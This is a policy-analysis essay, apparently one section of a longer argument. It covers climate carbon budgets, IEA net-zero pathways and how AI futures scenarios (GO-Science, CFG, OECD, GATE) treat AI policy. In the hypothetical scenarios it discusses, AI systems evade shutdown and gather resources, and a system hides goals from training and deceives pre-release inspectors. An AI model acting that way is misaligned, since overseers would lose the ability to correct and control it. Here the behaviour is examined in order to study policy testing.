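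According to an encyclopedia definition quoted on the wiki Decko, backcasting is used to check that a desired future is physically feasible and to find the policies that would lead to it. Much of the criticism of climate pathways concerns a separate question, whether any government would adopt those policies.

Energy researchers have long distinguished backcasting studies from other scenario studies. Mander (2008) classified British energy scenarios as either backcasting or "prospective", with prospective scenarios extending a set of key drivers forward. This is close to the distinction between pathways and scenarios, although both kinds were called scenarios.

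### Turning a temperature into a budget

Carbon dioxide suits backcasting because the warming it causes is almost proportional to the total CO2 people have ever emitted. A temperature limit therefore implies a limit on total emissions, and the unused part of that limit is the remaining carbon budget. A tonne counts the same whoever emits it, and about the same whenever they emit it, so governments can add up their planned emissions and compare the sum with the budget.

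*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate the carbon budget for 1.5°C. Human-caused warming averaged 1.24°C over 2016–2025, and the team expects methane and other influences besides CO2 to add 0.10°C, which leaves 0.16°C for CO2. Each 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 causes about 0.45°C of warming, so 0.16°C allows roughly 356 billion tonnes, counted from the middle of the decade. People had emitted 213 billion of those by the end of 2025, and the team sets aside another 7 billion for effects such as thawing permafrost. That leaves about 136 billion tonnes, close to their published estimate of 130 billion for the start of 2026.

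The Global Carbon Project, an international research team, gives a newer figure in *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, published in November. It puts the remaining budget at 150 billion tonnes and expects total CO2 emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes this year. At that rate, the budget would last about three and a half years.

Emissions that fall gradually leave more time. Suppose they start at *E* tonnes a year and fall in a straight line to zero over *T* years. On a graph, total emissions are the area of a triangle with height *E* and base *T*, which is *E* × *T* / 2. Setting this equal to the budget *B* gives

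*T* = 2*B* / *E* = 2 × 150 / 43.3 ≈ 6.9 years.

If emissions began to fall in January 2027, the world would have to cut annual CO2 emissions by a further 6 billion tonnes each year to reach net zero around the end of 2033. For comparison, the Global Carbon Project expects fossil emissions to fall by 0.4 percent in 2026, or less than 0.2 billion tonnes, partly because the conflict with Iran disrupted oil supplies.

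The formula also shows the effect of delay. A year of unchanged emissions uses up *E* tonnes of the budget, which shortens *T* by two years. If governments waited until January 2028 to start cutting emissions, they would have under five years to reach zero instead of almost seven, and the deadline would come a year earlier.

Higher temperature limits allow much more time. In the previous edition of its carbon budget, the Global Carbon Project estimated that 525 billion tonnes remained from January 2026 for 1.7°C and 1,055 billion for 2°C. If emissions fell in a straight line from their 2025 level of 42.8 billion tonnes, staying within these budgets would mean reaching zero in about 2050 for 1.7°C and 2075 for 2°C. Many governments adopted "net zero by 2050" as the date that went with 1.5°C, but it now fits 1.7°C better.

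The budget for 1.5°C is less certain than this arithmetic makes it look, because it is a small difference between large quantities. An error of 0.01°C in the estimate of past warming changes the budget by about 22 billion tonnes, or half a year of emissions. Forster and colleagues give a range of 1.0°C to 1.5°C for past human-caused warming, which is far wider than the 0.16°C left to allocate. Faster or slower cuts in other gases could raise or lower the budget by another 200 billion tonnes.

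Revisions to estimates of the remaining carbon budget can hide a year of emissions. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) notes that the estimate stayed at 130 billion tonnes from one year to the next, although the world emitted about 42 billion tonnes in between, because scientists had revised their estimate of past warming. The Global Carbon Project's figure fell by only 20 billion tonnes in a year, from 170 to 150. The project also raised its figures for past fossil emissions by about 0.3 billion tonnes a year, largely because cement reabsorbs less CO2 than researchers had thought, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026).

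Scientists can calculate the budget for a given chance of staying below 1.5°C, but somebody also has to decide what chance of failure is acceptable. The budget of 130 billion tonnes gives a 50 percent chance of success. For an 83 percent chance, Climate Change Tracker puts the budget at 30 billion tonnes, which the world has already emitted since January.

### From net zero in 2050 to dated actions

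In 2021 the British presidency of COP26, that year's UN climate summit, asked the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy policy, what the 1.5°C goal would mean for the energy sector. The IEA responded with a pathway to net-zero CO2 emissions from energy by 2050. As the IEA's *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) explains, the pathway also has to achieve universal access to energy and large cuts in air pollution. The first version, published as *Net Zero by 2050*, contained more than 400 dated milestones.

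The table below gives a few milestones from that report and its later updates. The figures in the last column come from *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage*, the IEA's summary of its 2025 outlook. "Stated policies" is a scenario in which governments carry out the policies they have adopted or firmly developed.

| Date | Milestone | Who would have to act | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
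| 2025 | No new fossil-fuel boilers on sale | Building regulators, boiler makers | Missed |
| 2030 | 60% of new cars are electric | Carmakers, governments that set vehicle standards | Just over 25% in 2025; above 50% by 2035 under stated policies |
| 2030 | Three times the renewable capacity of 2022 | Power companies, grid operators, planning authorities | 2.6 times under stated policies |
| 2030 | Energy efficiency improves by 4% a year | Governments that set building and appliance standards | 2% a year under stated policies |
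| 2035 | No new petrol or diesel cars on sale | Carmakers, national legislatures | About half of new cars still not electric under stated policies |

Governments adopted the renewables and efficiency milestones as global goals at the COP28 summit in 2023. This gave two steps in the pathway some political standing, but it did not make any country responsible for meeting them. A country can endorse tripling the world's renewable capacity without committing to build any itself. The IEA recognises that each country will have its own route, and it has no power to make any country follow one.

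National law can assign responsibility more clearly. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 requires ministers to set a legal cap on emissions for each five-year period, with Parliament's approval and after advice from the independent Climate Change Committee. The Committee reports to Parliament every year on whether the government is on track, and the government must respond.

Nobody has that authority at the global level, so analysts check progress by comparing policies with targets. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, up slightly from the 2.6°C it reported until 2024. If governments met their targets for 2030 and 2035, the figure would still be 2.6°C. It would fall to 2.1°C if they also met their binding long-term targets, and to 1.9°C if they met every pledge. Most of the gap between current policies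 and pledges therefore depends on promises for after 2035, which present governments won't have to keep.

### A pathway published beside scenarios

The IEA publishes its net-zero pathway every year in the *World Energy Outlook*, next to scenarios based on existing policy. It calls them all scenarios but distinguishes between types more clearly than the IPCC does. "Exploratory" scenarios fix the starting conditions and show where they lead, while "normative" ones show a way to reach a specific outcome. All use the same data on today's energy system and the same assumptions about population and economic growth, so readers can attribute differences in the results to policy, technology and goals. The 2025 edition had two of each kind.

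| IEA scenario | Kind | What the IEA fixes | Warming (2025 edition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current Policies | Exploratory | Laws and measures already in force; new technology spreads slowly | 2.9°C in 2100 |
| Stated Policies | Exploratory | Also policies that governments have formally put forward; fewer barriers to technology | 2.5°C in 2100 |
| Net Zero Emissions by 2050 | Normative | Net-zero energy CO2 by 2050, warming below 1.5°C in 2100 | Peaks at about 1.65°C |
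| ACCESS | Normative | Electricity for everyone by 2035, clean cooking by 2040 | No figure given |

Japan's standards for new cars show how the two exploratory scenarios differ. Both assume that carmakers meet the 2030 target of about 4 litres of fuel per 100 km. After that, the Current Policies Scenario keeps the figure at 4 litres, while the Stated Policies Scenario assumes that Japan keeps tightening the standard, to about 3 litres by 2050. A policy that lasts until 2030 doesn't determine what happens in 2040, so even in a scenario based on "existing policy", the modeller has to make an assumption about what governments will do next.

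The IEA dropped the Current Policies Scenario in 2020, when it found such a future "difficult to imagine". It brought the scenario back in 2025, explaining that the pandemic and the energy crisis were over. Evans and Nam (2025), in *IEA*, attribute the return to heavy pressure from the United States, which provides about 14 percent of the agency's budget. The reported pressure makes their account credible, but it is still reasonable to model what would happen if governments adopted no further policies. Evans and Nam also counted how often the report mentioned each scenario and found that the net-zero pathway got less attention than before.

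The 2026 edition kept the same three main scenarios. Evans (2026) reports in *IEA* that they changed little, even though the IEA described the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz as the largest energy shock in history. The edition also added a "case" in which countries respond more strongly to the crisis and oil and gas use falls faster. Beer (2026), in *IEA Sees Permanent Change in Energy Use, Mixed Prospects for Fossil Fuels*, counts five possible futures in the outlook and finds only incremental reductions in fossil fuel demand in four of them. Warming in the net-zero pathway now peaks at 1.7°C and stays above 1.5°C for decades.

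Calculating from the carbon budget gives roughly the same peak. If total CO2 emissions fell in a straight line from 43.3 billion tonnes at the start of 2027 to zero at the end of 2050, they would add up to about 520 billion tonnes. That is 370 billion more than the budget for 1.5°C, and at 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, the excess would add about 0.17°C of warming. The close match is partly luck, because the IEA models energy in detail and doesn't assume a straight line. Still, most of the overshoot follows from keeping the 2050 date while emissions stay high.

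### Reading the pathway as a forecast

The IEA says that none of its scenarios is a forecast, but readers use them as forecasts. Evans and Nam describe American critics who dismissed the Stated Policies Scenario as "disconnected from reality" and called business as usual the "likely scenario". The Current Policies Scenario assumes that new technologies spread more slowly than they have in recent years, so it does not represent business as usual.

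The National Center for Energy Analytics (NCEA), an American advocacy group, makes a similar mistake. Its *The return of realism in global oil forecasts* complains that scenarios built on "aspirations or promises" had underpinned the IEA's "forecasts" and drifted away from observed outcomes. Comparison with observed outcomes is a fair test of a forecast, and perhaps a partial test of the Stated Policies Scenario, which is meant to reflect where policy is heading. But a net-zero pathway does not assume that governments and companies will take the steps it sets out, and the world usually departs from it because they did not take them.

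The net-zero pathway's best-known result is easy to misread as a prediction. The 2021 report found that the world would need no new oil and gas fields beyond those that companies had already approved, provided demand fell as fast as the pathway requires. Quoted without that condition, the result becomes a claim about future demand. In the Current Policies Scenario, by contrast, the world needs new oil projects producing about 25 million barrels a day by 2035, roughly a quarter of today's demand. An oil company that takes either result as a prediction could lose a lot of money.

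### Paying later with carbon removal

The net-zero pathway overshoots 1.5°C, so to bring warming back to that level, people would have to take more CO2 out of the air than they put in. In the straight-line example, they would need to remove the extra 370 billion tonnes after 2050, or about 7.4 billion tonnes a year for the rest of the century.

The Global Carbon Project reports that new methods of carbon removal, which exclude conventional ones such as planting forests, currently offset less than 30 minutes of a year's fossil emissions. That is at most 2.2 million tonnes. These methods would need to grow more than 3,000-fold to provide all the removal required. Forests could provide some of it, but new planting currently offsets only about half of the emissions from permanent deforestation.

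Critics object that the prospect of removing carbon dioxide later makes delay look acceptable, since modellers can always meet a carbon budget on paper by assuming a technology that barely exists. Removal may also not fully reverse the warming. Forster and colleagues explain that removing a tonne probably undoes the warming from emitting one when the overshoot is small, but some model studies find that removal is less effective for larger amounts.

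Defenders of these pathways can reply that the alternative is to give up on 1.5°C. The IEA calls overshoot "now inevitable" and acknowledges that the removal technologies in its pathway are unproven at large scale. A pathway that relies on removal at least shows how much of it a return to 1.5°C would take. This is a good reason to publish such a pathway, but it gives little support to a government that treats the later steps as settled and postpones the early ones.

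### Routes that politics does not take

Riahi and colleagues warn that a model can find a politically infeasible solution. The same is true of the formula above, because it doesn't account for feasibility. If the budget fell to 10 billion tonnes, the formula would give the world less than six months to reach zero.

The IEA has kept updating its net-zero pathway as the world has moved away from it. Peak warming in the pathway rose from just below 1.6°C in the 2024 edition to about 1.65°C in the 2025 edition and 1.7°C in the 2026 edition. The IEA kept the 2050 date and the return to 1.5°C by 2100, so each year's delay led to a higher peak and more carbon removal later. The goal has also become weaker, because staying below 1.5°C and returning to it after several decades are different outcomes for a coral reef or a low-lying island. Resources for the Future, an American research institute, subtitled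 its *Global Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) "How the World Lost the Goal of 1.5°C".

Supporters reply that a pathway is meant to show what success would require, whether or not anyone is likely to do it. They can add that what is politically feasible changes over time. In the Current Policies Scenario, emissions in 2050 are about 10 billion tonnes lower than in the IEA's 2019 version, a difference equal to roughly a quarter of today's energy emissions. Solar power and batteries have become about 90 percent cheaper since 2010, and measures that once looked too expensive are now routine in many countries.

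Both sides have a point, but the reply has become less convincing for 1.5°C. Climate Action Tracker finds that collective climate action has essentially stalled for five years, with setbacks in some places cancelling out progress in others. Planners can guard against this problem by checking the required steps against what countries have managed before. The IEA's ACCESS scenario does this for electricity and clean cooking by building on the fastest progress in past national programmes. About 730 million people lack electricity, and in the scenario an average of 80 million gain access each year until 2035. Past success in India, Indonesia and China supports the plan better than a model's ability to find a solution does, though it doesn't prove that countries in sub-Saharan Africa can do the same.

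### What "least cost" leaves out

Many models choose the cheapest route to a target, but which route is cheapest depends on how the modeller compares costs at different times. Suppose removing a tonne of CO2 in 2070 will cost $300, and cutting a tonne today costs $100. Economists usually discount future costs, counting them for less the further away they are. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, the $300 in 2070 counts as only about $35 today, so it is cheaper to remove the tonne later. At 2 percent, it counts as about $125, so it is cheaper to make the cut now.

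The discount rate helps determine how much a pathway relies on carbon removal. Some people favour a high rate because they expect future generations to be richer, or because money invested now will grow. Others think it is wrong to give a cost less weight just because it falls on people born later. Readers cannot tell from the emissions curve alone which view the modeller took.

Costs also fall on different countries. If cutting a tonne costs $20 in a poor country and $60 in a rich one, a least-cost model places the cut in the poor country, even if the rich country has emitted far more in the past. Modellers can reply that where a cut happens and who pays for it are separate questions. The rich country could pay the $20, and both could end up better off than if it had spent $60 at home.

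That defence works only if rich countries provide the money. The IEA says cutting emissions at scale would require a stronger international push for investment in emerging and developing economies. If rich countries don't pay, poor countries may decline to make the cuts, and the pathway that looked cheapest in the model will then miss the target.

Modellers can make some of these judgements visible by turning them into conditions that a pathway must meet. The IEA did this when it required its net-zero pathway to provide universal access to energy, so the model could not save money by leaving poor households without electricity. Modellers can also publish results for several discount rates and several ways of sharing the effort. Governments would then have more than one pathway to the same temperature and would have to choose between them on grounds other than cost.

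## AI scenarios, and whether AI policy can be left out of them

Climate researchers wrote storylines without climate policy so that governments could test policies against them. The first of the five premises is that AI researchers can do something similar. A scenario only needs to leave out the policy that somebody wants to test, not all AI policy. The AI scenarios that several groups have published since 2025 differ in how much policy they include.

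### The British scenarios

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) gives British ministers scientific advice. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which came out in June, describes five ways that AI could develop by 2030. The team built them from six "critical uncertainties", factors that matter a great deal for the future of AI and that nobody can predict well:

- **Capability:** how fast AI improves, and at which tasks it matches or exceeds people.
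- **Distribution and model access:** how many companies and countries develop frontier systems, and who can use them.
- **Security:** whether systems stay under human control, and how much they help criminals and hostile states.
- **Adoption:** how widely people use AI and how much autonomy they give it.
- **Labour displacement:** whether AI mostly replaces workers or mostly helps them.
- **Global cooperation:** whether countries agree on common standards or drift towards conflict.

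Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty. The ends of the scale mark the range that GO-Science finds plausible for 2030, so a capability score of 1 still means systems substantially more capable than those of mid-2026.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
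| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scenarios follow three trajectories for capability. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both follow the first, in which progress slows after 2028 and AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030. In Slow Burn, organisations give AI limited autonomy, job losses stay within certain roles, and defences against cyberattacks generally keep pace. In Open Frontier, the gap has narrowed between the best commercial systems and open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Many countries benefit, but attackers gain more than defenders. Operators occasionally lose control of AI systems, which then gather resources and evade shutdown.

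In the second trajectory, rapid progress continues until AI can do most of what a remote worker does. In the Augmented Growth scenario, people still supervise most of this work, unemployment stays stable and allied countries share safety standards. In Transformation Economy, two American companies supply the leading systems, unemployment reaches recession levels, and only half of the displaced workers find new jobs. Only Take-Off follows the third trajectory, in which AI systems automate AI research and soon outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The United States and China are in an arms race, and the leading system hides goals that it picked up in training and that its developers haven't noticed.

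GO-Science does not estimate how likely each scenario is. It expects the real future to combine elements of several scenarios or to move from one to another, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 100 percent. Some groups do estimate probabilities. In August 2026, the appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the age of AI* put the chance of a plateau over the next 36 months at 5 percent. The three projections in this German framework differ only in the speed of progress.

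The British scenarios also leave out any intervention by the UK government, so that officials can test a range of policies against them. GO-Science recommends three exercises: stress-testing a policy in each scenario, backcasting from a preferred future, and asking how an unexpected shock would disrupt existing plans. The first two separate scenarios from pathways, much as this argument requires.

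### From 32 combinations to five

The method comes from an earlier set of scenarios, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, which more than 70 experts helped to build in 2023. That set had five critical uncertainties, because labour displacement was then part of adoption. The team defined two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030 for each uncertainty, which gives 32 possible combinations.

The team then used morphological analysis, a technique for finding which combinations of factors are coherent. Analysts compare outcomes two at a time, which is easier than judging whole futures. Suppose they decide that very rapid progress is incompatible with equal access to frontier systems. The other three uncertainties can still go either way, so this judgement removes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of the 32 combinations. Such judgements cut the list to 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse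 and informative.

The experts voted for variety, so the five scenarios are not a sample of likely futures, and a policy that works in four of them doesn't therefore have an 80 percent chance of working. A single mistake in the pairwise judgements can also remove a quarter of all combinations before anyone has described them.

The 2026 set, which replaced the earlier one, shows how such a judgement can limit a test. Its scenarios generally assume that more capable AI leads to more adoption. GO-Science acknowledges that very capable systems might be little used if access is restricted or if laws and habits hinder adoption. No scenario describes that future, although one would be useful to a minister considering a rule that slows adoption. Six uncertainties scored on a five-point scale allow 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, so officials have good reason to try variations on the five published ones.

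### Three other ways to describe AI futures

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) began with 25 parameters and kept nine that it considered relevant to major decisions and reasonably independent of one another. It treated each as a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, so there were 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations. CFG discarded many of these, grouped the rest, and then asked 20 experts from outside the AI industry for comments.

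CFG's *The future of AI* (July 2025) describes five scenarios, each with two endings. They differ mainly in whether AI-automated research brings rapid progress and whether one developer dominates or several compete. In Plateau, AI reaches technical limits and settles into narrower uses. In Big AI, a few companies supply capable agents and gain great power. In Diplomacy, a major incident in the late 2020s slows the growth of training runs. The other two scenarios are Arms Race and Take-off.

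CFG discarded some combinations because they were implausible and others because they were less relevant to policy. For example, it left out futures in which powerful open-weight models are available and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because it thought misuse mattered more to policymakers, though it did not consider these futures unlikely. A minister who tests restrictions on open-weight models against the remaining scenarios will therefore not see the cases in which the restrictions would do the least good.

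The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises mostly wealthy countries on policy, has a narrower set of scenarios that covers only AI capability. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It rates AI on nine abilities, including language, creativity and physical manipulation, where level 5 means human-level performance. In late 2024 the best systems were at level 2 or 3 on all nine. The team could not rule out any of the four scenarios on the evidence available by October 2025, and it gave no probabilities. The scenario in which progress stalls has no equivalent in the British set, where capability keeps rising in every scenario.

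Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, has built an integrated assessment model for AI. *GATE* (2025) describes the model, which has three linked parts:

1. Investment in chips, data centres and research produces "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms.
2. Effective compute determines which tasks AI can perform and how efficiently it performs them.
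3. Automation raises economic output, and part of that output goes back into AI.

The loop can make growth accelerate, but several factors limit it. Capital costs more to build up quickly, and tasks that only people can do may hold back the rest of the economy. How much these tasks hold it back depends on what happens to workers whose tasks AI takes over. *GATE* allows two extremes, in which these workers either all move smoothly to the remaining tasks or all leave the labour force.

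A simplified example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose a product requires ten equally necessary tasks, each done by one worker, and AI then takes over nine of them with unlimited capacity. Output can rise tenfold if all nine displaced workers move to the tenth task, but it cannot rise at all if they stop working, because one person still does that task. The gap is smaller when tasks can partly substitute for one another, and users of the model can adjust how far they do. Retraining and job-search programmes help determine which extreme is closer to the truth, so the choice of setting is partly an assumption about labour policy.

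*GATE* has no competing companies and no governments. A single "social planner" decides how much to invest and how much to consume, to make people's consumption over time as valuable as possible. This avoids arbitrary assumptions about the AI market but leaves out any race between developers. The planner isn't neutral, because it invests as a well-coordinated society would if it cared only about consumption.

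| | British scenarios | CFG | OECD (2026) | GATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Five scored narratives | Five narratives, two endings each | Four trajectories for capability | Computer model with adjustable inputs |
| Main driving forces | Capability, access, security, adoption, jobs, cooperation | Automated research, technical safety, competition, US–China rivalry | Computing power, data, algorithms, training methods | Investment, computing power, algorithms, automation |
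| Left out or barely varied | New UK policy | Job losses and public opinion as separate factors | Adoption, jobs, geopolitics | Competition, data, regulation |
| Where AI policy appears | In other countries' choices | In the choices of all governments | As an outside influence that the scenarios don't vary | Nowhere; the planner decides |

All four include the pace of AI progress and the supply of computing power. The three written sets also cover how much AI could speed up AI research and whether developers will run short of training data. *GATE* leaves out training data, so it could project automation too early.

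The written sets contain few numbers compared with the SSPs, which give population and income for every storyline. CFG projects only two quantities, the computing power used in the largest training run and a score for how well AI automates research. Two teams using its scenarios to study unemployment or tax revenue would therefore have to invent their own figures, and their results might differ for that reason alone.

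The scenario sets differ most in how they treat public opinion. In the British set, public trust is part of adoption, and GO-Science says it could be one of the most important factors. CFG dropped a public backlash from its core parameters because the backlash would act mainly through other factors, such as an international agreement. In CFG's scenarios, public opinion therefore has much of its effect through policy, and an analyst who removed the policy would also remove most of that effect.

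### An illustration: testing before release

Suppose a British minister is considering a rule that developers must submit a new frontier model to a public inspectorate before offering it in Britain. The inspectors would test whether the model could help with serious attacks and whether it tries to escape human control, and they could block its release. The rule is invented, and the verdicts below are judgements based on the five British narratives, not findings by GO-Science.

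| Scenario | Would the tests find the danger? | Could Britain enforce the rule? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Mostly | Mostly | Holds |
| Open Frontier | Only in the version tested | Hardly | Fails |
| Augmented Growth | Mostly | Yes, with allies | Holds, but adds little |
| Transformation Economy | Mostly | Only at great cost | Holds on paper |
| Take-Off | No | No | Fails |

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028, so the inspectors have time to learn their job. Agents typically fail by deleting emails or falling under an attacker's control, and a good test could reveal these failures. The rule has less effect on the scenario's other harms, in which hostile states use AI to mislead voters and many young people come to depend on AI companions. These harms develop after release, when large numbers of people use a system that may have passed every test.

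Inspection is much harder in Open Frontier. A developer can submit a safe model and publish it, and someone else can remove the safeguards a week later. The inspectors could test a version without safeguards and block its release in Britain, but people could still download it abroad. In this scenario, Western rules have little influence on the leading Chinese developers, and a criminal in another country could attack a British hospital with a model that isn't on sale in Britain.

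The British rule works best in the Augmented Growth scenario. Better tools for examining a model's internal workings let developers partly verify its reasoning, and allied countries share standards, so a developer can't avoid testing by launching elsewhere in the alliance. But most developers already put appropriate safeguards around deployment, so the rule would mainly require what they do anyway. It could still catch a developer that skimps on safeguards.

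In Transformation Economy, the inspectors can probably still do useful tests, because systems generally act as intended. Blocking a system would be harder, because two American companies hold nearly the whole market, British employers rely on their systems for most cognitive work, and continued access depends partly on relations with Washington. A minister could have the legal power to refuse a model but be unable to do so in practice. Even if she did refuse it, the rule would do nothing about mass unemployment, the main harm in this scenario.

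The rule fails in Take-Off for two reasons. The leading system would probably pass the test, because it is skilled at deception, its reasoning is too opaque to verify, and attempts to fix it only appear to work. The test would also come too late. The US government uses each new system first, close allies get limited access several months later, and public release follows several months after that. By the time a British inspector received the public version, the US version could have been running critical systems for most of a year.

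The results suggest two changes. The inspectors should test open-weight models with their safeguards removed, so that hospitals and banks at least know what attackers can do. The government could also require tests before anyone in Britain gives an AI system control of critical infrastructure, whether or not its developer has released it publicly. The government can enforce this rule on British operators even if it has no power over the developer. The rule would help in Transformation Economy and might limit the damage in Open Frontier, but in Take-Off a deceptive system could still pass the tests.

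Another analyst might reach different verdicts, particularly for Slow Burn, where spending cuts have slowed safety research and the inspectors' methods might not keep up. But the two analysts would then disagree about a stated assumption, which they could examine separately from their views on whether the rule is a good idea.

### Britain's choices and everyone else's

A testing rule does well in Augmented Growth because the scenario assumes that allies have already adopted effective safety standards after dangerous incidents. Other governments have therefore already put in place most of what the rule is meant to achieve. Take-Off instead assumes that governments and developers are in a race and give safety low priority.

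The scenarios include some British policy too. The allies with common standards include the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance to which Britain belongs, so the British government has presumably agreed to those standards. Citizens in the same scenario benefit from transformed public services, which a government must have paid for. In Transformation Economy, British planning law limits the country's supply of computing power. GO-Science leaves out new intervention in response to events. Existing law seems to continue much as it does in the IEA's Current Policies Scenario, and in all five futures neither regulation nor a public backlash has prevented the events described.

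Policy also helps explain why two of the scenarios diverge. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy describe AI capability in almost the same words, yet unemployment is stable in the first and at recession levels in the second. According to GO-Science, people keep their jobs in Augmented Growth partly because social, practical and legal considerations require human supervision. A shortage of computing power also contributes. An official using a scenario to test a new labour law would need to know whether the scenario already includes a similar one.

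Britain can manage these problems. The minister can take Britain's signing of the allied standards out of Augmented Growth, and most of the scenario will still hold. She can also ignore the small effect her rule would have on the speed of AI progress or on relations between the US and China. Like the town building a sea wall, she can treat other governments' choices as given, so a scenario should include them.

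An American official has a harder task. In Take-Off, American companies have merged into a public-private partnership, the US government decides who gets access, and operators have let an AI that nobody understands control critical systems. Without those choices, little of the story is left except the technical claims that AI can greatly accelerate AI research and that training can instil hidden goals. The official cannot use Take-Off to find out how a strict federal testing rule would perform while Washington neglects safety, because a government that adopted and enforced the rule would no longer be neglecting safety.

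China would have the same difficulty with Open Frontier, in which Chinese open-weight models are the standard choice outside the United States and Europe. Britain can treat that as a fact about the market, but it is partly the Chinese government's decision, because that government could restrict the release of such models.

A leading laboratory can treat even less as given. In Plateau, a fictional company called FrontierAI begins a training run with five times more computing power than any public model has used, and the scenario's two endings depend on the result. In one, the run brings modest gains and investors panic. In the other, it succeeds, a rival soon releases a comparable open-weight model, and a wave of cybercrime follows. A government can treat the run as an outside event, but FrontierAI decides whether to start it. The company can still treat the run's effect on its model as uncertain,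 since no one knows in advance how large the improvement would be.

CFG also writes governments' decisions into the second ending. In it, European governments decline to restrict open-weight models in 2027, and the following year the United States, the European Union and China ban the publication of models above a certain size. An official in any of those governments who wanted to test such a ban would first have to remove it from the plot, then decide whether the rest still made sense.

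The effect of an AI policy also depends on how rivals react. Suppose the leading American developer is 14 months ahead of the leading Chinese one, and a testing rule would delay American progress by three months. If China continues at full speed, the lead shrinks to 11 months. CFG counts any lead under a year as "narrow", so the rule would change the answer to one of the nine questions that define its scenarios. An analyst who kept the lead fixed at 14 months would miss this effect, which opponents would probably consider the rule's main drawback. If China adopted a similar rule, the lead would stay at 14 months.

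The contrast with climate policy is one of degree, since the United States and China also have a large influence on global emissions, and their climate policies affect what others do. But population and schooling, two of the main driving forces in the SSPs, depend on the decisions of billions of people, while the pace of frontier AI depends heavily on what a few companies spend and discover. Those are the companies that AI policy is supposed to regulate, and a description of AI progress that ignores their choices would miss much of what drives it.

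### When a description changes what people do

Scenarios can influence the choices they describe. Sarma and colleagues call the general problem reflexivity, meaning that forecasts change the events they predict. An optimistic forecast of AI progress can speed it up by attracting money and talented researchers, and a pessimistic one can have the opposite effect.

The main example is Moore's Law, which the chip industry turned into a plan. Companies, investors and governments could coordinate their research and spending around an expected rate of progress. Gordon Moore explained that everyone in the industry knew they would fall behind if they did not keep up with that rate. The forecast was useful partly because people acted on it, but this also made it harder to tell how fast chips would have improved without it.

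AI scenarios could have a similar effect if competitors use them as a schedule. Chip makers followed Moore's curve because each lost money by falling behind, and a laboratory that expects its rivals to automate AI research by 2029 may try to do so by 2028. A story like Take-Off could also have the opposite effect, because a government that finds it convincing has a strong reason to prevent what it describes. Whether a frightening scenario encourages a race or an agreement probably depends on whether its readers think their rivals will slow down too.

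A scenario hasn't failed if people read it and then avoid the future it describes. This influence on readers is a bigger problem for anyone who claims that a set of scenarios is free of policy, because the choice of which futures to publish can affect what governments do. GO-Science wants its five scenarios to be a shared baseline across the British government. That makes departments' plans easier to compare, but it could also lead all of them to overlook the same futures. GO-Science does tell officials to ask whether their own proposals make some scenarios more likely, so its guidance doesn't treat the future as fixed.

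Some of what scenarios describe is not reflexive, meaning that it doesn't depend on what people read or believe about it. If a particular training method has reached its limits, optimism won't make it work, although optimism may attract funding for the search for another. Nor do beliefs change whether inspectors can detect deception in a given system. These technical facts are the closest equivalent in AI to the climate's response to carbon dioxide.

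### Policy as a separate layer

Supporters of the first premise can reply that climate researchers faced a version of this problem and solved much of it by adding climate policy to their storylines as a separate layer. AI researchers could write storylines without AI policy, then specify who adopts which rules, when, and who stays outside them. An American official could then compare the same storyline with and without a federal testing rule. Sarma and colleagues recommend something similar for forecasts. They want forecasters to ask conditional questions about how AI timelines change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices, instead of giving a single date.

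Parts of such a layer already exist. GO-Science sets out its three capability trajectories in an annex that officials can use without the five narratives. The four trajectories from Hobbs and colleagues go further, describing what AI can do but not who uses it or under what rules. The team accepts that regulation and other policies could change the pace of progress, but says the direction and size of the effect are uncertain.

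Policy scenarios exist too. For a meeting of its Global Strategy Group, the OECD (2024) prepared four scenarios for how the world might govern AI. They differ in how much priority global governance gives to safety and responsibility, and how much it gives to inclusion and access. An analyst could combine them with the four capability trajectories to make a grid of 16 cells, much like the climate researchers' grid.

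That grid would not work well for testing policies. In the OECD's ideal scenario, governance achieves both aims and AI is trustworthy and benefits everyone, so the scenario includes both the policy and its success. A useful layer would include only what governments do, for example that twelve countries require tests before release, and leave open whether the tests work.

The capability trajectories would also need to change. Climate policy works by lowering emissions, which are a result of the SSPs, not an assumption. AI policy can slow the growth of capability, but the British scenarios take capability as a starting assumption. An official who takes "progress continues" as given and then adds a strict limit on training runs contradicts her own storyline. The solution is to start with questions that no government or company can decide, such as how much a given amount of computing power improves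 a model and how hard it is to detect hidden goals. Capability would then depend on both the storyline and the policy.

Suppose that in one storyline AI keeps improving in proportion to the computing power developers use. With no new rules, they use ten times as much by 2030, and with a limit on training runs, they use three times as much. The storyline is the same in both cases, so the difference in capability is the effect of the limit. In a second storyline, more computing power could bring almost no improvement, so the limit would make little difference to capability. A laboratory could use the same two storylines to decide whether to start a very large training run.

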